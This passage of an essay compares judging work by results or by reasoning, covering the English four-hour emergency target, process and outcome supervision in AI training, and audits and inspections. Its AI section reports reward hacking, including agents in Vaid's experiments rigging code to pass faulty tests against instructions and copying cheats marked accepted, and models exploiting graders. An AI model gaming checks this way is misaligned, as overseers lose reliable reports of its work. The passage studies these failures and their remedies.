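IFS reports a much smaller effect from the same research, a fall in deaths from 9 to 8.7 per cent. That is the death rate within a year, whereas the 14 per cent is for deaths within 30 days. An earlier version of the paper, by Gruber and colleagues, contains both:

| Deaths within | Expected without the target | With the target | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.9% | 2.5% | 14% |
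| 90 days | 4.8% | 4.4% | 8% |
| 1 year | 9.0% | 8.7% | 3% |

The absolute gain falls only slightly, from about four people in every 1,000 after a month to three after a year. The percentage shrinks because many more people die over a year, mostly from causes that an hour in an emergency department could not affect. If the estimates are right, most of the people the target saved were still alive a year later.

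The 30-day figure is clearly different from zero, but the one-year figure is much less certain, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to no fall.

The target added about $129 in spending per affected patient, nearly all of it payments for the extra admissions. Dividing $129 by 0.003, the fall in the one-year death rate, gives $43,000 for each extra year of life, if each person saved gains only one year. That rate is about the most the NHS usually pays for a treatment. If the true fall were half as large, the cost per year of life would double. But the target would be much better value if the people saved lived for several more years, and the payments overstate the cost of nights in beds that would otherwise have been empty.

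The IFS puts the total at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That would be roughly 3 per cent of all deaths in England, a large effect for an average saving of 21 minutes per affected patient.

### Was it the shorter wait that saved them?

The target changed several things at once, so the fall in deaths could have come from quicker care or from admitting people doctors would otherwise have sent home. Gruber and colleagues tried to separate the two by finding groups for which the target changed only one of them.

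They first compared 36 types of diagnosis. Patients with more dangerous conditions had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger increase in admissions, and their death rates fell most. This is weak evidence by itself, because almost anything that helps patients will prevent more deaths among those who are more likely to die.

The second comparison was between days when the wards were full and days when they had space. On full days the target produced fewer extra admissions but saved about as much time. If the admissions were saving lives, the target should have saved fewer people on those days, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

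That is better evidence, but it has one gap. A hospital short of beds will presumably drop its least useful admissions first. The few it still makes could be the ones that save lives, and then too the results on full and quiet days would look alike.

The causes of death fit the explanation that speed mattered. Deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, strokes and other problems with blood vessels, where faster treatment is known to help. Deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay would rarely affect, did not fall. But patients with sepsis also benefit from being in hospital, so this pattern does not rule out the extra admissions as the reason deaths fell. The stronger argument against that explanation is that the extra admissions brought little extra treatment.

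Shorter waits are therefore the more likely explanation, though the extra tests may have helped too. Gruber and colleagues did not separate the effect of the tests from that of the time saved, and the two overlap when a doctor orders a scan an hour earlier.

Later research on delays supports the general link. Jones, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality*, studied over five million people admitted to English hospitals through emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. They estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours.

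In their data, however, deaths began to rise only after about five hours. The patients whom the target sped up left within four hours and saved an average of 59 minutes, so without the target they would, on average, still have left before deaths began to rise. This makes the 14 per cent look rather high. But doctors try to treat the sickest people first, which would hide some of the harm of shorter delays in a comparison like this.

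### Harm to people outside the records

Fewer deaths among emergency patients would not show that the target did more good than harm overall. Gruber and colleagues counted deaths only among people who reached an emergency department. Their data would leave out someone who died at home while the ambulance queued outside a hospital, or a patient on a ward whose nurse had gone to help in the emergency department.

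The estimate of the four-hour limit's effect also held everything else about the hospital constant. By 2011, hospitals had spent years reorganising around the target, with separate queues for minor injuries and computer systems that warned staff when a patient passed three hours, so the estimate leaves out whatever those changes achieved and whatever hospitals gave up to pay for them.

Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked directly for side effects of the target. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found that waiting times improved greatly between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects people had predicted.

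Kelman and Friedman's result makes it unlikely that the target caused large and widespread damage that hospitals record. But the target did have some side effects. Inspectors had found patients waiting in ambulances, and Gruber and colleagues later found admissions that seemed to serve mainly to end the recorded wait. Kelman and Friedman could also look for damage only where there were data. Hospitals are most likely to neglect work that nobody counts, and researchers have the least chance of noticing neglect there.

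### Why a gamed target could still save lives

The four-hour target probably did more good than its critics expected because time in the emergency department was linked to survival. A nurse who hurried a patient to a ward at three hours and fifty minutes may have been thinking only about the clock, but the patient still reached a specialist sooner. Gruber and colleagues estimate that almost half of the time saved came from starting treatment earlier, and most of the rest from finishing there sooner.

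In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, speed and care were partly the same task for these patients, whereas at the Bristol eye hospital they competed.

A general time limit may have helped because it did not distinguish between patients. Doctors often cannot tell at first which patient with a vague complaint has sepsis. If they could, they would treat that patient at once and the target would add nothing. IFS argues that the limit worked by speeding up care for everyone, including people whose condition nobody had recognised yet. A limit only for patients with certain diagnoses would miss people not yet diagnosed and give hospitals a reason to change the diagnoses they record.

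The benefit might not hold under a tighter limit. With a two-hour limit, doctors might have to send people home before their test results came back. Gruber and colleagues warn that their finding applies only to the limit they studied.

### When a quarter of patients miss the target

The finding may not apply to the same limit today either. The IFS data come from a period when hospitals dealt with around 95 per cent of patients in time. By December 2019 the figure had fallen to 79.8 per cent, then the lowest on record, and it is now about 75 per cent. IFS specified that the target appeared to work well when hospitals were broadly meeting it.

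Like any pass mark, the limit gives staff no reason to hurry a patient who has already waited past it, because the headline percentage is the same whether that patient waits five hours or fifteen. This hardly mattered when few patients exceeded the limit, but many now stay 12 hours or more, and more delay is most clearly dangerous for them.

In 2020 an official review was considering replacing the four-hour target with several measures, including the average wait of all patients and the time to treatment for the most serious emergencies. An average counts every hour of waiting, including those after the fourth. But a hospital could improve its average by cutting ten minutes from the waits of a hundred people with sprained wrists while one very sick patient waited all night. The government has kept the four-hour target.

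Often nobody can tell whether the things that headline targets don't measure have got better or worse. NHS England now counts patients in corridors, but nobody has comparable figures from before the four-hour target. Delayed follow-up appointments also lack earlier figures. Without a starting figure, neither difference-in-differences nor a simple before-and-after comparison can show how a target affected these problems.

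A minister could avoid this by spending a year or two recording the work most likely to suffer before announcing a target, and then introducing the target in some regions before others. British governments tend instead to introduce a policy everywhere at once, as Propper and colleagues point out. They could evaluate the English targets only because Scotland had happened to gain control of its own health service a year earlier.

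## Judging AI systems by their results

AI developers, like the minister, have to choose between judging results and judging reasoning. Unlike governments that introduce a target everywhere at once, developers can train the same model twice under different rules and compare the two versions.

In *reinforcement learning*, developers let a model attempt a task many times, give each attempt a score called the *reward*, and adjust the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. A language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, so developers can judge the reasoning or the answer. *Process supervision* gives the model feedback on each step of its reasoning. *Outcome supervision* gives it feedback only on the final result, such as the answer to a maths problem, which is an output rather than an outcome despite the method's name.

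### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome supervision with process supervision on school arithmetic problems. For outcome supervision, they had a model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model on full solutions that people had written.

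The two versions did about equally well on final answers, getting 23.5 per cent wrong with outcome supervision and 22.3 per cent with process supervision. People then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each version. They found a mistake in the reasoning of 19.8 per cent of the outcome-supervised version's solutions and 11.4 per cent of the process-supervised version's. These figures are rough because the readers often disagreed. Both readers thought the solution was flawed in only 7.9 and 4.8 per cent of cases, respectively.

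In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number. The answer, 12, is right, so anyone who checked only the answer would have given the solution full marks.

Outcome supervision took much less work, since it needed only the answer to each problem and not a worked solution. Uesato and colleagues recommend it where there is a reliable and complete way to check the result, and process supervision elsewhere. They also warn that mathematics is a favourable case for judging by results, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other kinds of work, bad conduct can improve the result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction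 ratings.

### Grading every step

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tried process supervision on harder problems with far more human feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. They used the labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's work. They trained another reward model on final answers alone.

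Researchers compared a reward model that had learned from steps with one that had learned from final answers. They had a model write many solutions to each problem, took the solution each reward model scored highest, and checked its final answer. The reward model that had learned from steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9 per cent right and the other reward model got 63.8 per cent. Choosing the most common answer gave 61.3 per cent.

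So grading the steps worked better, even though the researchers judged it by final answers. This is probably because marking a long solution "wrong" gives very little information, whereas a step-by-step grade shows where the first mistake is. The comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the models were trained on the same solutions, with their best reward model replacing the human graders. Step-by-step grading worked better again.

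They also thought process supervision was safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A final answer is only a stand-in for good conduct, and a model may learn to exploit the difference. Safety measures often make a model less capable, which discourages developers from using them, but process supervision seemed to make models better, at least in mathematics.

But the graders could follow the mathematics and had the correct final answer, and the minister has neither advantage. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. Anyone can score a finished layout by its size and power use, but scoring the designer's steps takes detailed knowledge of chip design.

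### Why developers went back to final answers

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get when developers rewarded only results that a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for formatting its responses correctly, but not for the content of its reasoning.

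For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training compared each one's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes everything in the four successful responses more likely, including any bad steps that didn't prevent a right answer. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

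During training, R1-Zero's score on a hard American mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses also grew longer and included more checking of earlier steps, which nobody had rewarded directly.

Guo and colleagues tried rewarding steps and gave it up for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic grading may be poor and human grading is too slow for training on this scale. And if another model does the grading, the model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. They also suspected that making a model reason as people do would stop it from finding better methods. They add that their failure does not prove that rewarding steps can't work.

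This can be reconciled with the OpenAI results, because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. Guo and colleagues agree that step graders are good at that. Problems arise when a model trains against the grader for a long time, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

Rewarding only answers left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the later model, R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the answers slightly less accurate. Tasks such as writing have no checkable answers, because no simple rule can determine whether a response is good. For these tasks the developers relied on reward models, but they used them only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead R1 to exploit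 them.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts lists might write one that just stores the right answers to the ten lists in the test, so the program passes but can't sort any other list.

To measure reward hacking, researchers need a second way of judging the work, just as the patient survey gave an independent check on hospitals' waiting times. *Countdown-Code* describes a small test environment where a model can either solve a mathematical task or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Researchers can count separately how often the model passes the check and how often its solution is correct. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, AI systems repeatedly revise code to improve its score on tasks they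 can see, and researchers also test the code on tasks hidden from the systems.

The most detailed recent experiments concern what happens when AI systems see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used AI agents, which are models that can read files, run tests and submit work by themselves. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the test might require an output of 13 when the right output was 12, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code that treated the test cases specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

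Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added one sentence, which told lone agents that work counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of those agents, 44 per cent cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, and what they saw there made a large difference:

| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
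| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. Fewer agents copied the cheat when it had been caught, but many still did, and in some of the other experiments most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. He also considers a simpler explanation, that agents learn from the record how to pass a test they would otherwise fail. Both probably play a part, since the label changed how often agents copied the same code, but many copied it whatever the label.

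Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but the share reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In small teams, warnings worked better before anyone had accepted the cheat, when 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82 per cent when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

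Bevan and Hood feared something similar among hospital managers, who might learn to game the system by watching others get away with it. The behaviour of AI agents is poor evidence about managers, because managers have careers to lose. But Vaid was able to keep the gaming the same and change only whether the system accepted it, which nobody did in England.

These experiments probably exaggerate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always persist, as every agent in the large networks followed the rules on a second problem.

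Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has also passed hidden tests. This makes sense because an agent can't write code to match answers it has never seen. The approach still depends on the hidden tests being correct.

### Rewarding actions before their results are known

Developers can also reduce the incentive for reward hacking by changing when they give the reward. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. Training could teach it to nudge users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action by itself, a later change in their tastes would not raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still change users' tastes by accident, but training would not push it to do so.

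In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method along these lines, called MONA. An overseer scores each action by how good its consequences seem likely to be, and the model gets no reward for what actually follows. For example, a model might write the tests for a program and then the program itself. If its reward depends on passing, training favours easy tests. Under MONA, the overseer rates the tests before the program exists, so writing easy ones brings no later reward.

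The method does not prevent a trick that fits within a single action, such as code that looks fine but isn't. It also gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. That is a serious loss for the minister, who wanted to judge surgeons by results because he couldn't tell beforehand whether an operation was a good idea.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a way of checking results that is much harder to game. Lean is a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and Lean's kernel, the core of the program, checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

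Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company used Lean to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. In 24 days, Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents produced a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines.

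The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups would take about four years to read at one line a second, eight hours a day. But nobody has to read all of it to know that the theorem is true, because Lean has checked every step. Human checking had been less reliable. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in the published argument for one important part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

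Checking a proof with Lean differs from process supervision because Lean examines only the steps of the finished proof, not the guesses and dead ends through which the agents found it. The overseer sees whether Lean accepted the proof, a result that a layperson can read. That result reflects whether the proof is valid, even when the agents are under pressure to get it accepted, because Lean accepts only valid proofs unless its kernel has a bug. A test of a computer program is weaker because it tries only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers every case in its statement.

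Lean can't check whether the statement matches what people meant. As Cureton and colleagues summarise it, the classification sorts the finite simple groups into three families, including the groups "of Lie type", and 26 exceptions. If somebody had defined "of Lie type" so loosely that it included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it. If a mistake in the definition of "simple" meant that no group qualified, any claim about all simple groups would be true, including that they all belong to the same family.

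So a mathematician still has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, and check that nobody has added an assumption. These are a tiny part of the 43.1 million lines. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need the same scrutiny, because a mistake in one of them cannot make Lean accept a false conclusion. But groups of Lie type are an advanced subject, so a minister would need an expert even to check the statement and its definitions. If developers reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts and let it choose what to prove, training will favour statements that are easy to prove, so people should settle the statement first.

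### A conference that wants more than a correct proof

By contrast, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their own results. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. For the 2027 conference, the organisers limited each author to five submissions and made the papers and authors' names public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

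Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk.

The STOC call for papers still requires the written paper to contain proofs that readers can fully verify. The video serves a different purpose. Researchers go to a conference partly to learn from one another, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions is little use to them, even if the theorem is sound. Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but for this purpose a correct proof is only an output. The outcome is what other people learn from it, which Lean cannot produce.

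A video is an imperfect measure of understanding, because viewers cannot ask the speaker questions. An author could rehearse a script written by AI, while someone who understands the work deeply might explain it badly. The policy document says that the paper remains the main thing under evaluation, but the video instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

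Submissions roughly doubled despite the new rules, from about 800 in each of the previous two years to 1,665 on the public list for 2027 on the STOC submissions page. If each video is 25 minutes long, watching them all once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, and the committee suggests that they will be most useful when somebody suspects that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper. Ten minutes of live questions would be a better test in those cases, though the reviewer would have to understand the paper well enough to ask them.

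## Combining results with reasons, audits and inspection

A good explanation and a bad one may sound equally convincing to a minister who asks a surgeon about an operation, or to a reviewer who asks about a proof they cannot follow. Asking could still help if people make better decisions when they know they will have to explain them. Psychologists have tested this by making some people answer for their reasoning (process accountability) and others for their accuracy (outcome accountability).

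### Do people decide better when they have to explain themselves?

The early laboratory results favoured process accountability. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge other people's attitudes. Answering for results made the judgements vary more for reasons unrelated to the right answer. People's stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right when they answered for the process. Patil and colleagues report two explanations from psychologists. People who answer for results may be under too much stress to think flexibly, and they cannot learn how to be accurate just from being asked to be.

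In 2011 de Langhe and colleagues found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. A teacher can mark an essay by adding up points for reasoning and style, or by comparing it with essays marked earlier. Adding up points works when each feature contributes a fixed amount to the right answer. Process accountability made people more accurate on a simple task of this kind, but the advantage disappeared on a complex task, where the features did not simply add up. Patil and colleagues say that outcome accountability did better on the complex task, but Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, report that the two groups did equally well.

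Hoffmann and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In one, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. They had 250 practice rounds and saw the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of its estimates well enough for someone else to reproduce them. On new bugs, that group's typical error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. The difference could easily be chance. The second experiment used a simple task on which explaining should have helped, but it didn't help there either. Having to explain an estimate only made people less confident in it.

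The bug experiments are closer to the minister's situation than the earlier ones, because everybody earned money for accuracy and some people also had to give reasons. They suggest that requiring reasons from people who are already rewarded for results does little to improve their accuracy, at least over an hour or two in a laboratory.

Patil and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the older experiments apply to real organisations. First, people in the process groups usually did not know what kind of reasoning the researchers wanted, so they had to think broadly. Hospital staff know which explanations their managers accept, and can supply one without thinking any harder. Second, people in the process groups were often interviewed about how they had decided, which may have made them feel respected, while some outcome groups were only offered a bonus.

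### Ten months of forecasting

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both kinds of accountability for much longer. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could change their forecasts until each question closed. They all first had 90 minutes of training in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or both equally.

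The measure of accuracy was the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance to "yes" and 25 per cent to "no". If the answer is yes, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

If the answer is no, it is 1.125. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5.

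Exaggeration does not improve this score. If a forecaster believes that the chance of "yes" is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

Forecasting scores are harder to game than most hospital measures. Lower scores are better, and forecasters expect their lowest score when the probability they report, q, equals the probability they believe, p. Someone who believes 75 per cent expects to score 0.375 by reporting it, but 0.5 by reporting 100 per cent. Forecasters also could not alter the outcomes, since none of them decided whether North Korea tested a missile.

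Scoring people's reasoning was more complicated. Half of the process score was based on four measures that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's previous three years: how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they cited, how many news stories they opened and how many detailed comments they wrote. For the other half, about 11 trained forecasters rated each written explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

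| What forecasters answered for | Error score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Results and reasoning | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group that answered only for results was the most accurate. Assigning a 63 per cent probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question would give a score of 0.277, and assigning 59 per cent would give 0.330. These scores are for each group's average forecast. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually, and those who answered for both did about as well as those who answered only for results.

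Individuals who answered for their results were about as accurate on early questions as those who answered for their reasoning, but they did better on later ones. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. That advice is useless in a single session, but people can work out how to improve over ten months of regular feedback.

In every group, people who reported using the methods from the training made better forecasts. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate. This may be another case of Goodhart's law. In earlier years, people probably wrote detailed comments because they were interested in the question. Rewarding comments would produce more of them without making people more interested.

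Having forecasters answer for their reasoning did make their explanations more useful to other people. Forecasters outside the experiment read the explanations and could then change their own forecasts. For every 1,000 readings, about 90 forecasts improved if the writer answered for reasoning and about 70 if the writer answered only for results. About 85 per cent of the changes were improvements, and the changes helped by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A hospital where surgeons learn from each other's explanations could gain in the same way.

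Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. The unaccountable group scored 0.411, far worse than the 0.282 of the outcome-accountable group in this comparison. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group. They recruited its members through news coverage, with fewer entry requirements, and gave them no training or feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, because untrained people who were accountable for results scored 0.269, but the lack of feedback may have mattered a great deal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that accountability by itself helps.

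A minister would need help to copy the process score, because trained forecasters rated the explanations. The tournament was also an unusually good setting for judging by results, with many questions, clear answers and quick feedback. A minister can still take from it that asking experts for reasons as well as results need not do much harm to the results, and gives other experts something to learn from and check.

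### Keep the exact measures uncertain

Bevan and Hood propose three remedies for gaming that do not require the overseer to follow the reasoning. One is to stop telling people in advance exactly what will be measured. The government would publish its rules for choosing the measures in advance, but reveal the chosen measures and the scores only after the year ended. They think this is needed only for very specific targets, because a general standard, such as treating patients with dignity, gives a manager little to game even with plenty of warning.

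In the earlier example based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for speed led a hospital team to spend its whole 50-hour week on speed. Suppose the minister instead promises to pay 2 an hour for either speed or care, and tosses a coin at the end of the week to decide which. A team that spends all its time on speed gets either 100 or nothing, while one that spends 25 hours on each always gets 50. The average payment is the same, so a team that dislikes risk will split its time evenly. The minister also needs to measure only one task each week.

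This works only if the minister can measure care when the coin toss selects it. If every measure in the lottery left out follow-up appointments, an eye clinic would have no reason to protect them.

An uncertain threshold could also reduce the bunching of reported times just under the limit. If officials waited until the end of the year and then drew the ambulance limit at random from between six and ten minutes, a crew would gain much less by changing eight and a half minutes to just under eight. But a clerk willing to falsely record five minutes would still meet any limit.

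The obvious objection to choosing the measures afterwards is that it is unfair. A hospital might spend a year improving its eye clinic and then learn that the government had judged it on hip operations. This approach also gives up one of the main benefits of the English targets, which was that everybody knew what to concentrate on. And a minister who has already seen the figures can choose the most flattering measures. A public draw would prevent that if officials fixed the list of possible measures beforehand.

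The evidence for this remedy is thin. Psychologists have argued that people who know what an overseer wants quickly settle on an acceptable answer, whereas people who don't know look for weaknesses in their own decision. *Accountable for What?*, a study of public-sector decision-making, tested a related idea in one online and one classroom experiment. It found only tentative support for the claim that people put more effort into decisions when the standards are general. It did not test random measures or look for gaming.

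The forecasting tournament also kept part of its scoring secret. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated the process score but not which four activities counted towards it, and those held accountable only for that score still made the worst forecasts. Hiding a measure makes it harder to game but does not make it a good measure. NHS England, by contrast, publishes its scoring rules in detail, including the exact cut-offs between segments.

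### Have someone independent audit the data

Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks on the English figures an "audit hole", and suggest that a suspicious reader might doubt it was an oversight. A government that has promised shorter waits has a reason not to look closely at figures showing that waits have fallen. In the Soviet Union, the bodies that supervised factories had a stake in the same success indicators as the factories, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it.

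The auditor therefore has to be independent of the government as well as of the hospitals. Bevan and Hood favour something like the "Office of Performance Data" proposed by Robert Behn, an American scholar of public management. When they wrote, policy was moving in the opposite direction, with responsibility for auditing the quality of NHS data passing from the Audit Commission to the Healthcare Commission, which had no staff based in hospitals.

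An audit deters false records if people expect it to cost them more than they gain. Suppose a trust gains G if its false figures escape notice and loses P if an auditor finds them, which happens with probability q. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − q) × G > q × P

If auditors visit one trust in ten each year and always detect cheating, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain to deter it, or more than twice the gain if they visit one in three. Frequent audits work better than severe penalties because a chief executive who will lose their job for missing a target has little more to lose by cheating.

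Audits take up the time of clerks and managers, and of clinicians if the auditors need them to explain the notes. Their reliability also depends on the auditor. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, jokes that for a manager a good auditor is one who comes promptly, "signs anything, and goes away". A hospital that can choose its own auditor may look for one who will approve whatever it submits.

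Past spot checks did find false waiting lists, but auditors who read only the records will not notice ambulances queuing outside.

### Turn up without warning

Bevan and Hood's other remedy is to send people to hospitals on random days to look around and question staff face to face. A manager can clear the trolleys out of a corridor for an announced visit, but would have to keep the corridor clear all year to be ready for a random one. Suppose ambulances queue outside a hospital on 40 per cent of evenings. An inspector who visits on three random evenings has a 78 per cent chance of seeing a queue at least once, and six visits raise that to 95 per cent.

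Inspectors can also hear things that nobody records. Bevan and Hood cite research which found that inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes rarely left without a useful tip from a member of staff. At Bristol, staff were distressed by what was happening in the children's heart unit, and an inspector who talked to them might have learned of the problem sooner than an analyst waiting for enough deaths to rule out bad luck.

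Experts can fool inspectors, however. Harold Shipman's patients met him face to face and trusted him, and a confident surgeon may impress an inspector more than a careful one who admits doubts. An inspector without medical training can ask a nurse and a manager the same factual question separately, such as where patients waited last night, and compare the answers. But the inspector must also be a surgeon to judge whether a patient needed surgery.

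All public hospitals in Denmark had to pass regular accreditation visits, and critics complained that announcing the dates let hospitals arrange what inspectors saw. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to visits with or without notice. Of the 30 hospitals invited, 23 agreed to take part. The researchers found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators.

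This counts against the idea that surprise alone exposes much hidden bad practice. But a trial of 23 hospitals could easily miss a moderate difference. The visits also checked hospitals against an accreditation programme's indicators, which a hospital can meet on an ordinary day if it has the right policies and equipment. Ambulance queues change from hour to hour, so surprise should matter more when inspectors are checking those. The trial is a good reason to test random visits before paying for them everywhere, and to use them for problems a hospital could hide for a day.

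### Use bad results to start an inquiry

All three remedies produce more evidence, but the minister still has to decide what to do about a bad figure. Most hospital measures are more useful for deciding where to investigate than whom to blame. In the earlier example, about 13 sound surgeons and 6 poor ones had four or more deaths, so dismissing them all would be unjust to most of them.

Suppose other surgeons first review the notes and reach the right verdict nine times out of ten. They would wrongly condemn about one of the sound surgeons and correctly identify about five of the poor ones, so roughly 80 per cent of those condemned would be poor. The review would miss the four poor surgeons who had too few deaths to be investigated.

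Reviewers who know that a patient died will judge the decision more harshly, as Baron and Hershey's experiments showed. A fairer method is to give them the notes up to the decision, mixed with notes from similar cases in which the patient survived, without telling them which patients died.

Ministers are also likely to interpret a bad figure to fit their expectations. Patil and colleagues describe a study by Tetlock and others in which American managers read that teachers had adjusted test scores to satisfy a results-based system. Liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers by process instead, while conservatives mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter accountability for results. The two sides swapped positions when the story was about company personnel managers who had manipulated figures on minority advancement. It therefore helps to decide before an inquiry starts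 which findings would point to dishonest staff and which to a bad target.

The Institute for Government's *Accountability in modern government* (2018) recommends shifting the culture of British government from blame to learning and improvement. This would make it safer for hospitals to report their own failures, as St George's did. But a minister who never blames anyone may lose the pressure that seems to have helped shorten waits in England. One compromise is to keep consequences for long waits, which managers can do a lot about, reserve the harshest penalties for falsified records, and respond to deaths with a review first.

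### O'Neill's case for intelligent accountability

*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), an excerpt from the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, argued that the growth of targets and audit in Britain was damaging the work it was supposed to improve. Doctors were spending time on records that they could have spent listening to patients. Officials chose indicators because they were easy to measure. Some demands conflicted. Hospitals, for example, had to put emergencies first but were criticised for postponing planned operations, though they lacked the capacity to do both. "Perverse incentives are real incentives", O'Neill said, and professionals could hardly be blamed for responding to them.

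In *A View from Near Abroad*, O'Neill (2005) accepts that people who spend public money must answer for it, and calls for "more intelligent forms of accountability". In a later lecture on auditing, she judges forms of accountability by whether they give people a reason to act in a trustworthy way and whether they help outsiders decide whom to trust.

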